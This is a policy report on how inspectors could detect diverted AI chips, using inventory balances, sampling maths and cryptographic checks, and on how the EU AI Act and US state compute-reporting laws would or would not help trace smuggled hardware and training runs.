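Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, all of the same model, and holds a stocktake on 30 June.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 1 January | 10,000 |
| New chips delivered | +2,400 |
| Replacements from the repair centre | +120 |
| Failed chips returned for repair | −160 |
| Chips scrapped | −40 |
| Chips sold | −800 |
| **Should be present** | **11,520** |
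| Found in racks | 10,900 |
| Found in storage | 410 |
| Found failed, awaiting return | 90 |
| **Found in total** | **11,400** |
| **Inventory balance** | **120** |

All 410 chips in storage count towards the inventory, even if nobody has ever switched them on, and inspectors have to open the boxes to count them. The 90 failed chips also count because somebody might repair them. A failed chip should stay in the inventory until it leaves the building or a witness sees it destroyed. The 160 returned chips were removed from the inventory when the lorry collected them, and the 120 replacements are recorded as receipts under new serial numbers. The repair centre's records should show the other 40 as received but not yet replaced.

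The data centre is 120 chips short, but recording errors, not theft, explain 104 of them. The inspector finds from the delivery notes that the operator booked ten servers, with 80 chips, in June although they arrived in July. Another 24 failed chips went back to the repair centre, which confirms that it has them, but nobody at the data centre recorded the return. No record explains the remaining 16 chips, or two servers, so these are worth tracing. The inspector could identify them only because the supplier and the repair centre had also kept records.

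The IAEA routinely does this kind of cross-check. It matches the shipments one site reports against the receipts another reports, and sends governments a statement of the results twice a year.

### Making the balance come out right

A dishonest operator who had sold the 16 chips could hide the loss by recording 56 scrapped chips instead of 40. The IAEA calls the balance "material unaccounted for" (MUF). It calls unverified entries for waste, losses and corrections "MUF tuners", because an operator can adjust them until the balance looks right.

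Scrap and repair entries therefore deserve more attention than their small size suggests. An inspector can ask for the scan of each scrapped chip's identity number taken just before shredding, and can compare the site's failure rate with that of similar sites. If most sites write off 3% of their chips a year and this one writes off 5%, it is losing an extra 200 chips a year for every 10,000 it holds. Poor cooling might explain the excess, but the inspector would have good reason to check the scrap entries first.

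Two sites with the same owner can also hide missing chips by lending each other servers. If inspectors visit Johor on Monday and Kuala Lumpur on Thursday, a lorry can move the same 20 servers between visits, and both counts will match the records. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it by inspecting such sites simultaneously or within a short period. For chips, checking serial numbers should also reveal borrowing, because the same numbers would appear at both sites unless the operator relabels the servers on the way.

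A balance can also be zero when the operator has sold 16 new chips and filled their slots with 16 old ones bought second-hand, even though the data centre has lost some of its best hardware. A stocktake therefore needs to compare lists of identity numbers as well as totals.

### How many chips to check

Checking every chip at a large site is slow, so inspectors may prefer a random sample. If *m* items are missing out of *N*, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is about:

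1 − (1 − m/N)^n

Here m/N is the chance that a single check lands on a missing item, and (1 − m/N)^n is the chance that none of the *n* checks does. If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, 300 checks have a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing chip. The IAEA uses a slightly different formula because inspectors don't check the same item twice. It requires 296 checks for a 95% chance, or 228 for the 90% chance that the IAEA calls a high level of verification.

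The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips that are missing. If 1% are missing from a site with 100,000 chips, about 300 checks are still enough. Sampling is therefore very efficient at large sites, but much less so when the loss is small. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16 chips missing from the invented data centre, an inspector would have to check about 2,000 chips.

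Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the list of chips that should be there, because an inspector who picks chips from the racks can never pick a missing one. The operator must not learn which chips are in the sample until the inspector is standing in front of them.

### Labels and cryptographic checks

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip when they reach its slot. This is easy if the slot is empty but harder if it holds a substitute. If *q* is the chance of noticing a substitute, the formula becomes:

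1 − (1 − q × m/N)^n

Suppose inspectors who read labels notice only one substitute in ten. Each check then has a 0.1% chance of finding a substitute, and they need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per check, the inspection takes 250 hours instead of 25.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a substitute. Substitutes from the same workshop tend to look alike, so if the first one fools an inspector, the others probably will too. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Allen quoted an investigation by The Information. It found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines, a swap that thousands of label checks might not have exposed.

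With a cryptographic identity check, *q* is close to 1 for any chip that is switched on, because neither a dummy nor an older chip can sign with the missing chip's key. About 300 checks would then be enough. In practice, software could query every working chip at the site within minutes, so inspectors would need to sample only the chips in storage, which staff would have to unpack and plug in.

A dummy with a network connection could still forward the inspector's random number to the real chip in Shanghai and pass back a valid signature. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from outside networks or by timing the reply. Failed chips are a harder problem because many can't sign anything. A site could easily hide substitutes among supposedly broken chips, so it should not be allowed to let broken chips accumulate for long.

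### Who would inspect

A chip that disappears from a packaging plant never enters a data centre's records, so inspecting the data centre won't reveal the loss. Sampling from manufacture to destruction requires an inventory balance for every holder, and someone has to match each holder's shipments with the next holder's receipts. Inspectors at the recycling company have to take their sample before the chips are shredded.

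*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a draft rule that would provide much of the data. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to send BIS a spreadsheet listing each chip's serial number, new owner and new site, and whether it was lost. BIS could use these reports to calculate each owner's chip balance and draw random samples.

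Under the draft, an owner could transfer 100 chips every three months, or 400 a year, without reporting any of them. The draft would also record a scrapped chip's move to the recycler, but it has no status for a destroyed chip, so the recycler would remain its holder in BIS's database forever. Adding one more column to the spreadsheet would fix this.

BIS would struggle to do the inspections itself. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and only one of them covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. If checking a sample of 300 chips took a week, including travel and paperwork, that officer could inspect about 45 sites a year while doing nothing else. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly also limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

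Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, propose a much more ambitious plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would track new chips from production and use intelligence agencies and police to find existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Each of the two governments could verify compliance without having to trust the other's count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

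Until it does, certified private auditors are the most realistic source of extra inspectors, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes. The operator shouldn't choose them, as the allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case shows.

Inspectors could borrow a procedure that the IAEA developed for nuclear fuel factories. The operator regularly submits its operating data to a "mailbox", and inspectors visit at short notice on random dates. A data centre could likewise upload a list of its chips and their rack positions every night. Once inspectors arrived, the operator could no longer change the list to match what was in the building. This procedure would cost almost nothing and would make it harder to prepare dummy chips for a particular visit.

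### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Inspectors cannot count the smuggled chips in China, so researchers estimate the number from partial evidence. Trade data can show that a country is buying more chips than it seems to need. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, although only about 300 AI companies had started in all of Southeast Asia since 2013, fewer than in Germany. This evidence is at most suggestive, because a single cloud company can install tens of thousands of chips, and hardware sold through Singapore may never enter the country, as its prime minister said of Megaspeed's purchases.

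Another approach compares chip imports with the electricity available to run them. At roughly 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a megawatt supports 800 chips before accounting for cooling. If a country has imported 60,000 chips and its AI data centres have 50 megawatts, they can run at most 40,000. The other 20,000 warrant investigation, though they may be in storage or in a data centre that the researcher missed. Engadget notes that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so the 100 megawatts that OBON's purchases required should have stood out.

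#### Counting the sellers

Grunewald and Fist based their estimate mainly on reports about sellers in China. They assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors were active in 2024 and that each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They also allowed for a second route, in which one to ten cloud companies abroad each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips and passed on 40% to 99% of them. They gave this route only a 20% chance of having operated alongside the first. They then used a computer to draw thousands of random combinations from these ranges. The median was about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2023) had expected smugglers to move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried.

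The estimate depends heavily on a few large sellers. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips per vendor per month, or roughly 118,000 chips a year. But the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected averaged only about 200 chips per vendor per year, and at that rate 75 vendors would have sold 15,000. Grunewald and Fist raised the upper end of the sales range because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 chips or more, and because bigger smugglers may avoid reporters. Both reasons are sensible, but the estimate still depends on sales that nobody has observed.

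As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who mentioned their stock reported an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 in cards, which implies a total of roughly 100,000 chips across all the listings. Grunewald and Fist consider this figure unreliable because some listings were probably fake.

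#### Counting the cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half. The estimate combines two calculations. One multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, much as CNAS did, and gives a median of 700,000. The other starts from known cases of alleged diversion and gives 530,000.

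The list of cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators and reporters discover about a quarter of all smuggling. It based that share partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from the rate for chip smuggling. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the share, while a note gives 60% as the upper end. Lowering the share from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, so the assumed share affects the estimate more than almost anything in the list.

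Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of the H100-equivalents on the list. The Megaspeed entry is a rough estimate based on the number of chips the company imported (at least 136,000) minus the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites (about 86,000). No court has established that the remaining 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

#### Counting the plans

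On 9 July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in new data centres in the western region of Xinjiang. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, the reporters added up figures from investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings. These documents show what a company hopes to buy. A developer may exaggerate its plans to win land or cheap power, and it can cancel a tender if no one delivers the chips.

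Some retellings presented the planned chips as ones China already had. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* says China had the chips, but the article questions whether it could get them. Bloomberg's own sources were sceptical. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted chips in China at closer to 25,000. US officials' estimates have since risen. After the Super Micro indictment, Engadget relayed a later Bloomberg report that officials believed smugglers had already brought in at least 115,000.

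| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Bloomberg, July 2025 | Chips in planned Xinjiang data centres | More than 115,000 | None |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These figures are closer than they appear, because Epoch AI's covers an additional year, in which smugglers turned to more powerful chips, and measures computing power. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's figure. However, Epoch AI reused CNAS's range for the number of vendors in 2024, and both relied on many of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. None of the three figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent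 abroad.

### From a national shortfall to a buyer

Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips and inspectors can find only 80,000. The shortfall of 20,000 shows that there is a problem, but it points to a particular buyer only if that buyer dominates the market. The smallest number that a buyer can be missing is:

shortfall − all chips bought by everyone else

If the largest buyer bought 85,000 chips, the others bought 15,000 between them. Even if the others lost every chip, the largest buyer must be missing at least 5,000. If it bought only 30,000, the others could account for the whole shortfall, and the largest buyer might be missing none.

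The published estimates are much less precise than this example. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is several times larger than all the cases on its list combined. The estimate covers chips that arrived in China but doesn't establish which countries they passed through. It can help a government decide how many inspectors to hire, but using it as evidence against a company would be unreasonable.

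Sampling could connect the national figure to individual buyers if BIS had a list of every chip's serial number and last known holder. BIS could draw 300 of the 100,000 serial numbers at random and ask each holder to produce the chip. If a fifth of the chips were missing, holders would be unable to produce about 60 of the 300, and the list would name the last known holder of each. If one buyer was listed as holding a fifth of the country's stock, about 60 of the sampled chips would be its own. If 45 of those were missing, the buyer would be unable to produce three-quarters of its sampled chips, compared with about 6% for everyone else. The buyer might still have sold them lawfully to someone not on the list, so the investigator would ask for its sales records and move on to the next holder.

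## Laws that require reports of training compute

The developer who used a diverted chip knows what it computed, which an investigator can't learn just by finding out who lost it. Several laws now require the largest developers to report to a government. Whether these laws apply depends mainly on a training compute threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators wrote the laws to manage the dangers of powerful models, not to trace hardware, so the reports may lack information an investigator needs.

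An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak rate. If they average 40% of that rate, 20,000 H100s need about 15 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 146 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26. If each held eight H100s, the 300 servers that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would take about four months to reach the EU's threshold and more than three years to reach the American one.

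### The American scheme of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report on the most capable models they were training or planned to train. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024.

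In September 2024, BIS proposed turning the survey into a regular duty. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), American companies and individuals, and anyone located in the United States, would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

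- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, whose machines are networked at more than 300 gigabits a second.

The cluster threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, whereas BIS's current rule on remote access starts at about 760. A developer with 20,000 H100s could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster it didn't have to report. BIS would have learned about the run but would have had to ask where the chips were.

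Companies would have filed by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them and seven more days for any clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. This would have helped an investigator who started a year after a diversion, because the company would still have been filing. If it had falsely reported that it had nothing to report, the investigator could have used that dated statement against it.

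BIS had to ask about the training, the results of safety tests, "the ownership and possession of the model weights", and the measures that protected the weights. Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a developer stores its weights on a cloud company's servers. The answers would have given investigators a list of who lawfully held the weights before any theft, which none of the later state laws requires.

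The proposal did not ask for the chips' serial numbers. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, recommended adding a chip registry to track large collections of hardware. The proposed section also set no retention period or fine of its own. BIS would have treated the answers as confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

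BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had shared the work equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or eight weeks of one person's time, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 20,000 H100s.

President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule. The Commerce Department presumably still has the answers to its 2024 survey, but they predate most of the diversions that investigators are now trying to trace.

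### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

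A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. A compute total with a short explanation might be enough. The provider can argue at the same time that its model should not be classified this way, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

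The deadline can fall before training starts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers have to allocate computing resources in advance, so they know early whether a run will pass the threshold. A developer that books 20,000 H100s for five months would find it hard to argue on day 15 that it hadn't known the run would pass.

The Act's technical documentation is more informative than the notification. Article 53 and Annex XI require providers to record the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers only have to hand over this file if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it. Most non-EU providers must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market, twice as long as American exporters must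 keep their sales records.

Officials must protect trade secrets in these files, so an outside investigator would normally have to ask them for the information. But the Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, which gives the investigator names of models to ask about.

#### Powers since August 2026

The Commission's main enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* notes that models already on the market before August 2025 have another year. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send the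 provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission evaluates a model. Its subjects include the technical means providers must use to give access and the appointment of independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft regulation would let the Commission demand access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure.

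Access to weights would let an expert compare a suspected copy with the original. Access to hosting infrastructure is less useful for tracing chips, because a developer may train a model in one data centre and serve it to customers from another. The Commission can also request further documents under Article 91, but only to carry out its tasks under the AI Act, which do not include helping BIS to find stolen servers.

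### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed very similar laws. Each covers "frontier models", defined as models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. The act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies independent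 audits as the feature that the other two laws lack.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and, for some, the attorney general |
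| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years and after certain changes | Every year and after certain changes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Retention | Five years for anything the developer blacks out | Same | Same, plus a longer period for audit reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

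All three laws require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the report to include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This is the only routine filing likely to mention a model that the developer hasn't released.

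None of these reports has to state how much compute the training took. The developer calculates for itself whether the training run passed 10^26 operations. If it decides that the run did not, it files nothing and no official sees the calculation. The laws punish false statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer doesn't make a false statement by leaving out its compute.

The incident reports are no better for tracing chips. They cover deaths, injuries and certain other serious events, so a developer would not have to file one just because smuggled servers were found in its data centre.

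#### Statements of ownership

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company's names, addresses and three contacts, one of whom is responsible for answering questions from government bodies. It also requires a list of owners with a stake of at least 5% in a private company or 50% in a public one. Illinois requires the same details. An investigator could use the list of owners to find out who owns a subsidiary.

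The company must renew its statement whenever ownership of the frontier model changes. The renewed statement comes close to a custody record for weights because it gives an approximate date for the sale, but the law does not require it to name the model or the buyer. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer.

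#### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, though the developer can insist that they read it on site and take no copies. Although the developer picks the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.

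The audit covers the developer's safety procedures and public reports, and the law doesn't require the auditor to count chips. However, an auditor can't check whether the procedures cover every frontier model without knowing which models passed 10^26 operations. A competent auditor will therefore ask for compute records. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so an investigator could learn from the report that a particular log existed and then ask the developer for it.

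The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also points to the state's whistleblower protections, which New York lacks. An engineer who knows where the developer's servers came from may be more helpful than the audit, but the protections cover reports of catastrophic risk or breaches of the Act, not reports of smuggling alone.

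#### Who may see the filings

The states exempt incident reports and internal risk summaries from public-records requests. California and Illinois can share incident reports with the federal government, and New York can share both incident reports and internal risk summaries with other governmental bodies. BIS could therefore receive some of these documents, but they would rarely contain the information it needed. A subpoena for the developer's logs would be more useful, if the logs still existed. The five-year retention rule doesn't guarantee that they would, because it covers only material that the developer redacted from a published document.

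### Federal law and other countries

Congress could override the state laws but had not done so by the spring of 2026. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that an attempt to impose a moratorium on state AI laws failed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still described a state-led approach in March 2026. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

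The state laws also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the state has designated that rule as at least equivalent. Illinois will designate a federal rule only if the rule also requires comparable independent audits. If a federal law replaced all three statutes without requiring any reports, chip investigators would lose very little apart from those audits.

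South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a compute threshold. Some developers whose models took at least 10^26 operations to train have safety duties under the act, and must report to the science ministry on how they have met those duties. Like the American state laws, the act is meant to manage risk, not to record which chips were used for training.

### One training run, a year later

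Suppose a large American developer starts a training run on 4 January 2027 with 20,000 H100s. The developer doesn't know that 2,000 of them came from a data centre in Johor, whose manager secretly sold them to a dealer. The run lasts 150 days and uses just over 10^26 operations, and the developer releases the model in America and Europe in July. In January 2028, an investigator has the serial numbers of the 2,000 chips and wants to know which run used them and which weights that run produced. This case is about as easy as an investigator could expect, because the developer is honest and all the laws apply to it.

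| What the investigator needs | BIS's 2024 proposal | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the run | By 15 October 2026, if the developer had planned it by then | Within two weeks of knowing that it would pass 10^25 | Only a report on the finished model, in July |
| Total operations | BIS could have asked | In the technical documentation | Not required |
| Dates | BIS could have asked | Training time, but not necessarily dates | Not required |
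| Site | BIS could have asked | Not required | Not required |
| Chip identity numbers | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Hash of the weights | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who holds the weights | Required in answers to BIS | Not required | Not required |

The EU file is the most useful of the existing reports. If it lists 10^26 operations and 150 days of training, the investigator can work out that the run needed roughly 20,000 H100s and look for sites of that size. The American transparency report adds the release date. Neither document links chip serial numbers to a training run, so if the developer trained three models that year on different clusters, the investigator can't tell which model was trained on the diverted chips.

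The developer probably had the missing information at the time. Its scheduling software recorded which boards were running each job, and its storage system recorded when it saved each version of the weights. But no law requires the developer to keep these logs for a year, let alone keep them together.

A better rule would require a single file for each training run, with its start and end dates, the site, the identity numbers of the chips, the total number of operations and a hash of the final weights. At one kilobyte per chip, a list of 20,000 chips would take up 20 megabytes. The developer could keep the file and send the government only its hash when the run ended. The developer could not then alter the file unnoticed, and its rivals would learn nothing about its chips.

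New York could try to require chip lists from developers without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office decide what else a disclosure statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A developer might object that chip lists promote neither. The office could reply that it needs some record of the computing behind models to tell which ones the Act covers. That seems a fair reason to ask for the number of operations, but a less convincing one to ask for serial numbers.

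These laws are less helpful when a developer knows that its chips are diverted, because it then has a strong reason not to report. A company that trains a model in Shanghai for its own use, and never offers it in Europe or America, wouldn't have to file in either place. But if it puts the model on the European market, it must declare the compute or break the law. The declared total might exceed what its lawfully acquired chips could have done. If it declares nothing, and experts can show that the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Commission can fine it for failing to notify without proving where the chips came from.

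### The dispute over compute as a trigger

Compute appeals to regulators because developers can count it and know it early. A developer has to reserve its chips before training, while tests may reveal a dangerous capability only afterward. Compute also leaves traces outside the company, such as electricity bills and chip purchases, so others can roughly check a developer's claim. California asks its Department of Technology to consider these same qualities in its required annual recommendations for changing the law's definitions, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027.

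MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version of New York's law covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The final version dropped the cost test. This was sensible, because a good discount on computing could have taken a developer outside the law. At 40% of an H100's peak rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour but only $98 million at $1.40.

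#### Efficiency and small models

Training compute doesn't measure how capable a model is. DeepSeek's R1, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek's own figures imply that training the base model behind R1 took only about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 3% of the American one. This estimate leaves out earlier experiments and relies on DeepSeek's own account, but even a total three times as high would fall just short of the EU's threshold.

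*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024) criticized computing thresholds when BIS proposed its quarterly reports. BIS believed at the time that all or virtually all models in use fell below its threshold. Since then, computing has become cheaper, which brings more companies above a fixed threshold and is a reason to raise it. Training methods have also improved, so capable models can stay below the threshold unless it is lowered, and no single number can address both concerns.

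The usual reply is that governments can revise the thresholds. Article 51(3), as reproduced in *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The European Commission says it could also add new thresholds, and can designate models based on their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. These powers work well for a popular model like R1, but poorly for a model that the Commission has never heard of. The American states have no comparable power to designate a model below their threshold.

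#### Splitting a run between companies

A developer could also try to divide training between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands the weights to another, which adds 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model under California's definition, since later modifications count. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet that threshold. Read literally, this definition covers neither company. The law combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't explicitly combine their compute, so the two companies could even have the same owner.

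A court might reject this reading, since the law also says that the total includes the original training run. New York copied California's wording, while Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model with the specified computing power. This is less of a problem in the EU, where the threshold depends on the total computation behind the model, whoever performed it. The states could fix the problem by adding one sentence specifying that the total includes all the compute behind a model, even if another company supplied some of it.

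#### A lower threshold for keeping records

Most of this dispute is about whether compute is a good measure of danger. For tracing, compute only has to identify runs that are large enough to be worth recording, and a threshold of 10^26 operations is much too high for that. The 300 rented servers in Malaysia would have passed a threshold of 10^24 in about 12 days. A run of that size costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a company that can spend that much can also keep a short record of the run.

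Lowering the threshold for full reports this far would give officials more reports than they could handle, many of them about harmless models. Requiring developers to keep the file and produce it on request would avoid this. The EU has a similar rule for most general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, whose providers keep technical documentation until an authority asks for it. But developers who release their models openly are partly exempt below the systemic-risk threshold, so even in the EU an investigator might find that there is no file to request for a model like R1.

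## Calculating training compute and checking it against chip capacity

If a developer has filed nothing about a training run, an investigator can still estimate the training compute from the finished model or from the chips that did the work. For a language model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the chips perform two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold.

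For models that use only part of their weights for each token, the formula uses the number of active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, also takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An investigator who has the weights file can count the parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the developer used for training. That number has to come from a technical paper, a data log or an insider.

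The estimate from the chips is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 35 days. If the scheduling logs show that the chips were busy for 35 days, the two estimates agree. If the logs show 47 days, the investigator should ask what the chips were used for during the other 12.

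Recomputation, which saves memory, could be an innocent explanation. If the chips recalculate all the intermediate values from the forward pass instead of storing them for the backward pass, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six. The chips then perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a third more than the formula gives.

Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP utilisation, which leaves out repeated operations, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes them. With full recomputation, the same chips can have a model utilisation of 40% and a hardware utilisation of 53%. If a log doesn't specify which measure it uses, an investigator's compute estimate can be off by a third.

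### What counts towards the total

Under the recitals to the EU's AI Act, training compute includes all computing meant to improve a model before its release, such as the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, that is more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that doesn't know the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

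This rule spares small companies that adapt a model for their own customers, but it leaves a large gap for tracing. A company with smuggled chips could use more compute to modify a model of that size than DeepSeek reported using to train the base model behind R1, and still not become the provider.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose broad counting rules because developers who want to stay below a threshold have a reason to count narrowly. They would count all the computing a developer uses to produce the final system, even for recomputed values and abandoned versions of the model. They argue that earlier guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in the Commission's June 2025 draft contained exclusions that developers could exploit.

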